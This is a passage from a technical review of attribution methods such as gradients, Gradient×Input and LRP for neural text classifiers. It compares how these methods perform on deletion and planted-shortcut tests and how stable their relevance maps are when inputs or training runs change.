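| Gradient×Input, norm over dimensions | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient×Input, average over dimensions | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |

On sentence pairs and tweets, the gradient norm was far better than random, while signed Gradient×Input, averaged over dimensions, was no better than random. Taking the norm of the products instead of their average made Gradient×Input as good as the gradient norm. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging hundreds of values smooths out the differences between tokens.

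The leave-one-out results are a reason for caution, because a method that measures the effect of removal should do well on a removal test. It did on the LSTM of Arras and colleagues, but here it was close to random on two datasets and much worse than random on film reviews. LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for texts with random tokens removed, also did worse than random on the reviews, as did the averaged version of Gradient×Input.

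Redundancy could make leave-one-out uninformative on long reviews, but it does not clearly explain why leave-one-out would do worse than chance. When several signed methods fail in the same direction, the cause may be how the experiment handled signs rather than the methods themselves. This study's comparison of signed and unsigned scores is therefore less reliable than its comparison of the gradient norm with random order.

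The gradient norm did badly on another test in the same study. Atanasova and colleagues tried to predict the model's confidence from how much the words' scores for the predicted class differed from their scores for the other classes. With high and low confidence equally represented, the average error for BERT on sentence pairs was 0.26 for the gradient norm, 0.28 for random scores and 0.16 for Shapley values estimated from random orders of removal. The gradient norm could identify influential words but was almost useless for estimating how much evidence there was for the class.

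### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got round the problems of deletion by building the right answer into the training data. They added examples that contained special tokens and set the labels of those examples by a simple rule. If the model learns the rule, the special tokens must be the most important ones. They used three rules:

- **Single token**: one special token means label 0 and another means label 1.
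- **Token in context**: those tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair**: both special tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The added examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the rules with several tokens, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that a token on its own would not predict the label or be unusual in the data.

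They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On new examples where only the rule predicted the label, LSTMs and BERT were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models that had never seen the special tokens in training were right 50% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary texts dropped by 0.6 percentage points or less, so the models were still realistic classifiers.

The evaluation uses precision and rank. Suppose the shortcut is an ordered pair of tokens, and a method ranks them first and fifth. The precision is 50% because only one of them is in the top two. The rank is 5 because a developer has to read down to the fifth token to find the whole shortcut.

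Bastings and colleagues compared six versions of the gradient, two of Gradient×Input, eight of Integrated Gradients, and LIME. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even at finding simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. That description fits the gradient norm, which Ebert and colleagues later used successfully to find numerical ratings in film reviews.

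This is better evidence than a deletion test in one respect, because the right answer doesn't depend on how a classifier responds to text with words deleted. The results hardly changed when the researchers used only examples in which the shortcut contradicted the original label.

But tests with planted shortcuts are also biased, in favour of unsigned scores. When the shortcut is an ordered pair of tokens, the network may well treat the second token as evidence for the other label that the first token overrides. A signed method would then be right to give the second token a negative score, but it would do worse on the test for not ranking that token near the top. A single-token shortcut doesn't have this problem.

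The shortcuts are also much simpler than most evidence in text, because one or two tokens determine the label and the rest are irrelevant. A method that reliably finds those tokens is useful to a developer looking for flaws in the training data, but it might still score words inaccurately in a mixed review where twenty words each contribute a little.

### Which methods the studies compare

The conflict between the two groups of studies is smaller than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly test different things.

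| Study | Models | Gradient norm | Gradient×Input | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arras and colleagues, 2016 | CNN | Yes | No | ε-rule |
| Poerner and colleagues, 2018 | CNN, recurrent networks | Yes | Yes | ε-rule, signal-take-all |
| Arras and colleagues, 2019 | LSTM | Yes | Yes | ε-rule, four gate rules |
| Atanasova and colleagues, 2020 | CNN, LSTM, BERT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bastings and colleagues, 2021 | LSTM, BERT | Yes | Yes | No |
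| Wu and Ong, 2021 | BERT | Yes | Yes | Older rules, unsigned |
| Ali and colleagues, 2022 | Transformers | No | Yes | CP-LRP |
| Achtibat and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 | No | Yes | CP-LRP, AttnLRP |
| You and colleagues, 2025 | BERT | No | No | CP-LRP, AttnLRP |

The two studies that favour gradients do not test LRP, and the three that test modern LRP rules on transformers leave the gradient norm out of their main comparisons. Only Wu and Ong compare the gradient norm with LRP on a transformer. They found no clear difference, but they used LRP rules that are now out of date.

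Gradient×Input appears in both groups, but its results vary too much between experiments to support an indirect comparison of the gradient norm and CP-LRP. The gradient norm beat it easily on BERT in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, while CP-LRP beat it by only a modest margin in the study by Ali and colleagues. This difference doesn't show that the gradient norm would beat CP-LRP, because signed Gradient×Input was no better than random in the first study and far better than random in the second.

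Good evidence shows that LRP with signal-take-all orders words better than either gradient method for LSTMs. For transformers, CP-LRP and AttnLRP clearly beat Gradient×Input, but it is still unclear whether they find influential tokens better than the gradient norm does. A planted-shortcut test that included AttnLRP and ranked its scores by absolute value would be a fairly easy way to find out.

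## Why a small input change can redraw a relevance map

A deletion test evaluates the relevance map of a single, unedited text. A map can pass this test and still look completely different after a tiny edit to the text that leaves the prediction the same. Gradients and LRP are both prone to this instability, for partly different reasons.

### Measuring instability

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* measures how far a map R moves when the input changes from x to x′:

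instability = (sum of the absolute changes in the scores of R) / ‖x − x′‖

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) compare the input being explained with other inputs to find the largest ratio of change in the map to change in the input. They search only a small neighbourhood of the original input, because there is no reason to expect very different inputs to have similar maps. They measure the change in the map by its Euclidean length.

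Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the ratio only to compare methods, because no particular value is ideal. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) warns that a very low ratio is also undesirable, because the map may not be responding enough to the input. For example, a method that gave every token a score of 1 would have a ratio of zero.

A relevance map is unstable if a small change to the input changes the map greatly while the model stays fixed. Numerical blow-up is a separate problem that can occur with a single input, when dividing by a number close to zero produces enormous scores. Maps of the same text can also differ because the models differ, as when two classifiers are trained from different random starting weights or someone deliberately alters a model's weights or biases to change its maps.

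Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the small changes to images of handwritten digits that most altered the maps. Every method they tested was affected, including Gradient×Input and LRP with the ε-rule. Methods that repeatedly perturb the input, such as LIME, were generally less stable than gradient methods. In a photo of a dog, an almost invisible change lowered the predicted probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map.

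### What counts as a small change to a text

The ratio needs a distance between inputs, which is harder to define for text than for images. There are at least four candidates:

- **A shift in embedding space.** This suits the formula, but the shifted point usually matches no token. Small shifts also add up. Moving each of the 120,000 numbers in a newsgroup post by 0.01 gives a total distance of about 3.5.
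- **A synonym.** The meaning barely changes, but the embedding may move a long way. Pretrained embeddings put words from similar contexts close together, so "good" can be nearer to "bad" than to some of its synonyms.
- **A typo.** A reader may not notice it, but the tokenizer may split the misspelled word into several pieces. The two maps then have different lengths, and someone has to decide how to match their scores.
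- **One deleted word.** The remaining tokens are easy to match, although their positions may shift.

*Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (2024) proposes judging closeness by meaning, so that inputs with similar meanings should get similar explanations. It tests the idea on images. For discrete inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest comparing an example only with real examples from a data set that lie within a chosen distance of it.

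A large change in the map is not always a fault, because changing the input can change a word's role in the network. In the small network from the earlier sections, deleting "slow" lowers the Gradient×Input score of "great" from 8 to 4. The leave-one-out score of "great" also falls, from 7 to 4, because "great" no longer has any effect through the second hidden unit.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think a map's purpose determines whether it should be stable when the model is not. A developer debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to understand the subject the model was trained on needs the influences that persist across similar inputs, so the map may have to be more stable than the model.

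### A near-tie under max pooling

Suppose a filter in a convolutional classifier responds to "dull" with 1.00 and to "tedious" with 0.99. Max pooling keeps the larger value, so f is 1.00. A slight change to the input then raises the response to "tedious" to 1.01.

| | f | Gradient | Gradient×Input | LRP, winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses 1.00 and 0.99 | 1.00 | 1, 0 | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0 |
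| Responses 1.00 and 1.01 | 1.01 | 0, 1 | 0, 1.01 | 0, 1.01 |

The output rises by only 0.01, but all the relevance moves from "dull" to "tedious". Under both Gradient×Input and LRP, the scores change by 2.01 in total while the input changes by 0.02, a ratio of about 100. If the response to "tedious" had moved only from 0.999 to 1.001, the ratio would have been about 1,000. The ratio has no upper limit, because even the smallest change that crosses the tie between the two words moves all the relevance from one to the other.

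LRP fails here because of the winner-take-all rule. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends dividing relevance in proportion to the pooled values instead. The scores would then move only from 0.503 and 0.497 to 0.502 and 0.508, and the ratio would be about 0.5.

In long texts, the proportional rule can assign most of the relevance to word pairs that had no effect on the pooled value. If one pair in a 400-token post gives a response of 3 and the other 398 pairs each give 0.1, the first pair gets only 7% of the relevance.

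A single near-tie would rarely redraw a whole map in that newsgroup classifier, because each of its 800 filters passes on only its own share of the relevance. A large change requires one dominant filter or many near-ties at once. Repetition could cause many near-ties. If a phrase occurs twice in a post, every filter that covers only that phrase responds identically to both copies, and the software has to choose between them.

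### Conflicting evidence at a sigmoid

LRP can also be unstable where gradients are not. Suppose f is the sigmoid of a sum to which "funny" contributes 1.00 and "long" contributes −0.99. The total is 0.01 and f is 0.5025. The identity rule passes all 0.5025 back through the sigmoid. With ε near zero, the ε-rule then gives

- "funny": 1.00/0.01 · 0.5025 = 50.25
- "long": −0.99/0.01 · 0.5025 = −49.75

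If the contribution of "long" becomes −1.01, the total is −0.01 and f is 0.4975. The LRP scores become −49.75 for "funny" and 50.25 for "long", so both signs flip even though f falls by only 0.005. Gradient×Input stays near 0.25 and −0.25 because the slope of the sigmoid is almost the same at both totals. If both weights are 1, the instability ratio is about 10,000 for LRP and 0.25 for Gradient×Input.

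The problem is that the sigmoid returns about 0.5 for an input near zero. Bach and colleagues justified splitting relevance in proportion to each input's share of the total for tanh and ReLU, which both return zero at zero. With tanh, a total of 0.01 produces a relevance of about 0.01. The ratio of relevance to total is therefore about 1, and the scores are about 1.00 and −0.99. They hardly change when the total becomes −0.01.

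Achtibat and colleagues trace the instability of earlier softmax rules to the same cause, since softmax also returns positive values when its inputs are zero. The error compounds as relevance passes through many layers. Multiplying a relevance score by 50 nine times would be enough to reach the scores of around 10¹⁵ that they saw in Llama 2.

AttnLRP avoids this by leaving part of the relevance in a hidden bias. The same approach would work for the sigmoid. The sum would get its value times the sigmoid's slope, or 0.0025, and the words would get about 0.25 and −0.25. The hidden bias would keep the remaining 0.5. But this brings back saturation. If the sum were 5, the output would be 0.993, but the words would share only 0.033.

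In LSTMs, signal-take-all avoids this blow-up because it sends no relevance through the gates' sigmoids.

### What ε buys and what it costs

A larger ε limits the size of the scores in the sigmoid example, but it doesn't stop them from changing sign:

| ε | Scores at a total of 0.01 | Scores at a total of −0.01 | Relevance that reaches the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 50.25, −49.75 | −49.75, 50.25 | 100% |
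| 0.01 | 25.12, −24.87 | −24.88, 25.12 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 4.57, −4.52 | −4.52, 4.57 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.50, −0.49 | −0.49, 0.50 | 1% |

The signs still flip because ε takes the sign of the total, so the denominator jumps from ε to −ε as the total crosses zero. Keeping ε positive, as in the formula in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021), would be worse for totals that can be negative, because with ε at 0.01, a total of −0.01 would make the denominator zero.

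A larger ε also loses more relevance. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes this loss as a way to remove noise, which is reasonable if weak or contradictory contributions are noise. But a review with strong praise and equally strong criticism also produces contradictory contributions, and ε would make both fainter on the map.

The loss also occurs where no stabiliser is needed. For example, with tanh and a total of 0.01, both scores are already small and stable, but an ε of 0.01 still halves them.

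### Why gradients become noisy with depth

A ReLU network's gradient changes abruptly whenever a unit switches on or off. In the small network, h2 = ReLU(−x1 + 3·x2) switches off when "slow" (x2) falls below 2/3. Lowering "slow" from 0.67 to 0.66 raises f only from 3.31 to 3.34, but the gradient for x1 changes from 4 to 2 and the gradient for x2 changes from −7 to −1. Max pooling has the same kind of switch where inputs tie for the maximum.

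A deep network has many more switches, and each one affects all the paths that run through it. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in networks with random weights. They fed each network 256 evenly spaced numbers between −2 and 2, one at a time, and plotted the output's derivative. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually with the input. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with almost no relation between the derivatives at neighboring points.

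They explain this by counting active paths, since only these contribute to the gradient. They assume that half the units in each layer are active for any given input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs, so half the units that are active for one input are also active for the other. The proportion of active paths the two inputs share therefore halves with every layer, and the correlation between their gradients is 1/2^L after L layers. For 24 layers, that is about 0.00000006.

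Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay because some paths bypass the switches. The correlation is then (3/4)^L after L layers, or about 0.001 after 24. If the network also uses batch normalisation, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 for a 100-layer network of this kind if each layer's contribution is scaled to a tenth.

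We can't infer from these results how noisy a trained text classifier is. The proofs cover random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to shrink during training. The assumption about active units also describes typical pairs of inputs, and two nearly identical texts should share far more active units. Transformers also have skip connections, and BERT's GELU activations change smoothly instead of switching on and off.

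Achtibat and colleagues saw noise in the LRP maps of image transformers but not in those of language models, and they suggest this may be because text is discrete. But a map without visible noise can still change when the text does.

### The curvature argument

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose what the new map looks like. They took a photo, picked the map of an unrelated photo as the target, and used gradient descent to find a small change that minimised

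(distance from the target map)² + γ · (change in the network's output)².

Here, γ sets the balance between the two aims and is unrelated to the γ-rule. ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it could not guide the search. The researchers therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search and then tested the finished image on the original network.

They attacked 100 images for each of six methods, including the gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and LRP. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods, while the images looked almost unchanged. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Results were similar for three other network architectures.

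Inputs with the same output form a surface in the input space, and the gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who keeps the output constant moves along the surface, so the gradient can change direction quickly only if the surface bends sharply. For example, moving a distance d along a circle of radius r turns the perpendicular by d/r radians. If r is 0.01, a move of about 0.016 turns it by 90 degrees.

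Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound for networks with softplus activations. The change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. The curvature is in turn at most β·C, where C depends on the weights and β controls how closely softplus follows ReLU:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx))

As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound goes to infinity. The surfaces of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. In the max-pooling example, the inputs for which the larger response equals 1 form a right-angled corner at (1, 1), where the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

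The bound limits how much a map can change, but it does not prove that a harmful change exists for every image. It also covers only gradients, though Dombrowski and colleagues expect something similar for LRP because their attacks on it worked equally well.

The LRP result is surprising because the positive rule was used in every layer except the first. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* had found this type of LRP much more stable than gradients. As a handwritten "2" slid across an image, the network's output varied little, and only the LRP map changed fairly smoothly. The two findings are compatible because a continuous map can still change steeply, and sliding a digit sideways is a much weaker test than searching for the worst possible change.

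Attacks on text are more constrained than attacks on images. An attacker can change a pixel by any small amount but can only swap one token for another, and there may be no token whose embedding lies in the direction required.

### Smoothing and the γ-rule

Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing, which replaces ReLU with softplus when computing the map but leaves the classifier unchanged. Values of β around 1 worked well. For both gradients and LRP, smoothing recovered much of the original map from manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were less successful.

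SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 backward passes instead of one. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer network, β-smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and a particular noise distribution. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound on SmoothGrad's instability ratio. The bound halves when the standard deviation of the noise doubles, and it doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

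The γ-rule makes LRP more stable by favouring positive contributions. For a unit with a positive total, the message to input i is

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ + γ·zᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ · sum of all zᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise. The denominator can't approach zero unless the positive contributions do. The positive shares therefore add up to at most (1 + γ)/γ times the unit's relevance, which is 2 for γ = 1. In the earlier example with contributions of 5 and −4.99, the γ-rule with γ = 1 gives about 2 and −1 instead of 500 and −499.

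The γ-rule also makes the switching of ReLU units less abrupt. Under the ε-rule, the ratio of a unit's output to its denominator is 1 as soon as the unit is active, while under the γ-rule it rises gradually from zero. When "slow" is at 0.67, h2 has a total of 0.01 and a positive contribution of 2.01. The ratio is then 0.01/2.02, or about 0.005, so very little changes when h2 switches off.

The table shows the scores of "great" and "slow" on either side of the switch. SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the γ-rule and positive rule apply only to the first layer.

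| Method | "slow" at 0.67 | "slow" at 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4, −7 | 2, −1 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.03, −4.08 | 2.95, −3.85 |
| β-smoothing of the gradient, β = 1 | 2.94, −3.98 | 2.92, −3.94 |
| Gradient×Input or ε-rule | 8.00, −4.69 | 4.00, −0.66 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 3.65, −0.34 | 3.64, −0.30 |
| Positive rule | 3.33, −0.02 | 3.34, 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 7.33, −0.69 | 7.30, −0.66 |

The leave-one-out scores barely change, so removing either word has nearly the same effect before and after the jump in Gradient×Input. The plain gradient still measures sensitivity correctly, and that sensitivity does change at the switch. The smoothed versions measure either the average sensitivity over nearby inputs or the sensitivity of a slightly different network.

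The LRP rules that make maps more stable also make them less faithful. The γ-rule gives each word only about half its leave-one-out score, and the positive rule nearly erases the evidence from "slow". Sixt and colleagues showed that in deep networks, the positive rule can also produce maps that don't depend on the later layers. Such maps may be stable because they have lost information about the prediction.

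Unlike ε, γ doesn't absorb relevance, but according to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the main problem with these rules is that such settings must be adjusted for each dataset. That paper recommends the γ-rule for the lower layers, where maps need the most smoothing, whereas Sarpong and Commey describe it as a rule for the upper layers.

The simplest version of the γ-rule boosts positive weights and assumes that no input is negative. But text embeddings contain negative numbers, and a positive weight times a negative input lowers the total. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a generalised version that handles both signs. It boosts negative contributions when the total is negative, so in the sigmoid example it would limit the size of the scores but not stop the signs from flipping.

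Software can also limit the choice of LRP rules. According to *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026), the PyTorch attribution library Captum offers only the ε-rule and has no built-in way to assign different rules to different layers.

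## Measured instability in text classifiers

In their survey, Lyu and colleagues list instability as a weakness of gradient methods and LRP, because minimally different inputs can receive drastically different relevance maps. The mechanisms are fairly clear, but only experiments can show how much the maps of trained text classifiers change. The two papers they cite for this claim offer little evidence on that, since one tested images and the other illustrated the effect on text with a single example.

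### The two sources of the claim

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked the saliency maps of 512 images that a network had classified correctly. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and searched for the changes that altered the map most without changing the predicted class. In a photo of a trailer truck, this moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it.

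The attacks worked on gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, although Integrated Gradients was the hardest to disturb. In a smaller test on 100 images, the researchers also attacked Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method closely related to LRP.

Even random noise had a large effect. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly added or subtracted 8 at each pixel, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This matters more to most users than the attacks do, because their inputs are more likely to vary randomly than to be attacked.

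The text paper is Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Its method, input reduction, has three steps:

1. Compute the Gradient×Input score of every word for the predicted answer.
2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. Recompute the scores and repeat, stopping before the prediction changes.

Feng and colleagues applied this to questions about a paragraph, questions about an image, and pairs of sentences where the model decides whether the first implies the second. They shortened only the question or the second sentence. To find the shortest possible inputs, they also let the search try removing any of the few lowest-scoring words. Both kinds of question shrank to an average of 2.3 words, and the second sentences to 1.5. For example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the correct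 answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Crowd workers could not do the same. Their score on the questions about paragraphs fell from 80.6 with the full questions to 31.7 with the reduced ones. When they had to choose between a reduced question and one shortened at random, they preferred the reduced one only 54% of the time. Feng and colleagues report similar reductions for sentiment analysis, where the model reads a single text.

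These results imply that the word rankings changed as words were removed. If the rankings had stayed fixed, the remaining words would have been among the highest-scoring words of the full input, and often they were not. But removing most of the words is a large change to the input, so these results don't show that small changes alter the rankings.

The evidence for a sudden change comes from one question about a contest, in which "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one word was removed. Those importance scores were computed with leave-one-out, which needs no backward pass, unlike gradient saliency and LRP. Lyu and colleagues' claim about gradient and LRP maps of text therefore has more support from later studies than from the two they cite.

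### Measures of similarity between maps

Most of these later studies compare maps with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. It is 1 if two maps rank the tokens in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. A third measure is the number of top-ranked tokens that the two maps share.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose a text has ten tokens. Two have scores of 5 and 4, and the other eight have scores from 0.08 down to 0.01. The table compares two ways the map could change.

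| Change in the map | Spearman | Pearson | Top two tokens shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight unimportant tokens reverse their order | −0.02 | 1.00 | 2 of 2 |
| The first and last tokens trade scores | 0.02 | 0.23 | 1 of 2 |

A reader would not notice the first change, but the second moves all the colour from the most important word to an irrelevant one. Spearman's correlation is near zero for both. Many texts consist largely of words that barely affect the class, so a low rank correlation may mostly reflect reordering among words with scores near zero. Pearson's correlation has the opposite weakness, since one very large score can dominate it.

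Overlap measures also need a baseline. The top halves of two random rankings share half their tokens on average, so an overlap of 60% is close to chance. Some studies use the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens in both top groups by the number in at least one of them. The top quarters of two random rankings have a Jaccard similarity of about 14%.

### Word swaps that keep the prediction

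In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested Integrated Gradients and LIME on three transformers. They replaced words with near neighbours in an embedding space that keeps synonyms close together. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and a sentence encoder had to rate the new sentence as similar to the old one. Among the altered texts that kept the original predicted label, they selected the one whose map was furthest from the original map. As a control, they selected an altered text at random.

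The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the original and new Integrated Gradients maps for film-review sentences. BERT-adv is a BERT model trained on adversarial examples to make its predictions harder to change.

| Words swapped | DistilBERT: search | DistilBERT: random | RoBERTa: search | RoBERTa: random | BERT-adv: search | BERT-adv: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
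| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Random selection accounted for much of the drop. With up to 10% of the words swapped, the rank correlation for DistilBERT fell by 0.35 with the search and by 0.20 without it. The search had even less effect on the other measure: the top halves of the two DistilBERT maps overlapped by 77% with the search and 81% without it. This suggests that much of the extra drop in rank correlation came from changes that hardly affected which words were in the top half.

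The correlations would be somewhat lower still if Sinha and colleagues had not replaced negative values with zero before averaging. But they also included the swapped words in the comparison, which may overstate the instability, since a new word can correctly receive a new score. Comparing only the unchanged words would show how much a swap changes the rest of the map.

The output can also change a lot while the label stays the same. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick". DistilBERT still classified it as negative, but its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57. A map that changed along with that drop could be entirely accurate. The results for RoBERTa are stronger evidence of instability, because its average confidence stayed at 0.98 after four swaps while its maps changed a great deal. Even so, the logit can change with little effect on a probability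 that close to 1.

BERT-adv had the least stable maps in the table, although its training was meant to make it more robust. Sinha and colleagues did not include an ordinary BERT model, so we can't tell whether adversarial training made the maps less stable or merely failed to help. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) found that adversarial training made gradient maps much more stable on images.

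Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, ran a broader test of gradient saliency (the sum of the absolute derivatives), Integrated Gradients and attention weights. They used five datasets and six kinds of model, including convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT. Their search first finds the words whose masking changes the map most. It then tries up to 15 substitutes for each word and keeps the one that most lowers the Pearson correlation with the original map without changing the predicted class. It can replace up to 40% of the words.

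For every dataset, model and method, the search changed the maps more than random swaps did. No architecture was clearly more stable than the others under gradient saliency or Integrated Gradients. In one news story, a few swaps lowered the correlation between the Integrated Gradients maps to −0.07, while the model's confidence in the "world news" class fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

One of those swaps replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which changes who the story is about. Other common substitutions in the study were "goldman" for "reuters" and "cinematographic" for "movie". Part of the measured instability therefore comes from changes in meaning or odd wording.

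Awkward substitutes are probably not the whole explanation, though. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) used language models to suggest words that fit the context. The resulting texts were more fluent, yet the maps changed even more.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues also compiled a fixed list of the most effective substitutions and applied it to new texts without using the model. These substitutions still changed the maps more than random swaps did. An attacker may therefore not need access to the classifier, and an author who prefers certain words could have a similar effect by accident.

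### Stability with a limit on the output

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, used a stricter definition of an unchanged prediction, requiring the model's score for the predicted class to stay within a set distance of its original value. They replaced a limited number of words with synonyms and, among the texts that met this requirement, searched for the one with the lowest Spearman correlation between the old and new maps. They call this correlation "stability", and higher is better.

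The tests used 200 texts from each of three datasets. The table gives the results for BERT. Occlusion is a form of leave-one-out that replaces each token with a reference value.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Yelp reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Gradient norm | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

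Random scores give negative correlations because the search picks the worst of many altered texts. A correlation of zero is therefore better than chance in such a search, and the −0.07 in the news story is less extreme than it looks.

The gradient norm is much more stable than Gradient×Input. One likely reason is that Gradient×Input depends directly on the embedding, so swapping a word can change the score, or even its sign, when the gradient stays the same. The gradient norm also ignores signs, so its greater stability is an advantage only if the reader does not need them.

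Yin and colleagues' other test, sensitivity, keeps all the words in place and perturbs only the embeddings of the tokens that a map ranks highest. It measures the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. A smaller value is better. On film-review sentences, the average was 0.55 for the gradient norm, 0.81 for Gradient×Input and 0.85 for random scores.

The gradient norm has an advantage on this test because both measure the same thing. The result provides little evidence about which words contributed most to the output.

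Yin and colleagues also propose a method that scored best on both tests. It moves the embeddings in several small steps that lower the class score, then ranks tokens by how far their embeddings moved. Their sensitivity test uses the same kind of search, which partly explains the method's high score there, but its stability score depends less on this similarity.

### The nearest evidence on LRP

None of these word-substitution studies tested LRP, so they don't show whether LRP is more or less stable than gradients on text. Yin and colleagues included DeepLIFT, but DeepLIFT does not use LRP's rules for transformers.

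The closest direct comparisons of the two methods use images, and neither method is consistently more stable. LRP was more stable than gradients in the experiment with a sliding digit, but no harder to manipulate in the attacks by Dombrowski and colleagues. LRP could therefore be more stable in everyday use but equally vulnerable to an attacker.

Yin and colleagues' figures for Gradient×Input don't show how stable LRP is, because the two methods differ on BERT. CP-LRP treats attention weights and divisors as constants, which might remove one source of sudden changes, but the attention weights still change with the text.

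Yin and colleagues' search needs only the finished map, not the formula that produced it. Researchers could therefore apply it to CP-LRP and AttnLRP as well as both gradient methods, using the same texts and the same limit on the output.

### Different maps from different training runs

Maps can also vary when the text stays the same. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of a pretrained transformer. They tested 16 combinations of four transformers and four datasets, and compared the top quarter of the tokens in texts that both classifiers in a pair put in the same class.

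They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose top layers they had reset to random weights. The table gives the average Jaccard similarities. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model on texts with tokens removed.

| Method | Two training runs | Trained model and randomised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
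| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

An average Jaccard similarity of 68% means that the two maps share about four fifths of their top tokens. For the gradient norm, the similarity varied widely, from 47% for RoBERTa on film reviews to 81% for DistilBERT on biographies.

The second column is more worrying. A classifier with random top layers cannot do the task, yet its gradient maps resembled the trained model's maps as much as those of a second trained model did. The randomised copy kept the trained model's transformer and so shared most of its weights, but the maps should still have differed more. Sixt and colleagues found a similar fault in several LRP rules on images, and the results here suggest that gradient norms on text also have it to some degree.

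Gradients are implementation invariant, so if two classifiers give different gradient maps for the same text, they differ in their embeddings or in how they respond near that text, even when they predict the same label. Zafar and colleagues therefore claim too much when they present the comparison of training runs as a test of implementation invariance, on the grounds that the two classifiers are almost functionally equivalent.

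Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as one cause. If several words in a review praise the film, models from two training runs may both classify it correctly while relying mostly on different ones.

Scoring larger units of text may reduce the variation. *More Than Words* (2021) scores whole sentences instead of tokens. For BERT on film reviews, SHAP ranked the same sentences in the top quarter for two training runs in 53% of cases. Sentence scores were more consistent than token scores in 8 of 12 combinations. However, an exact match is more likely when there are only a few sentences to rank, and a sentence score does not show which word mattered.

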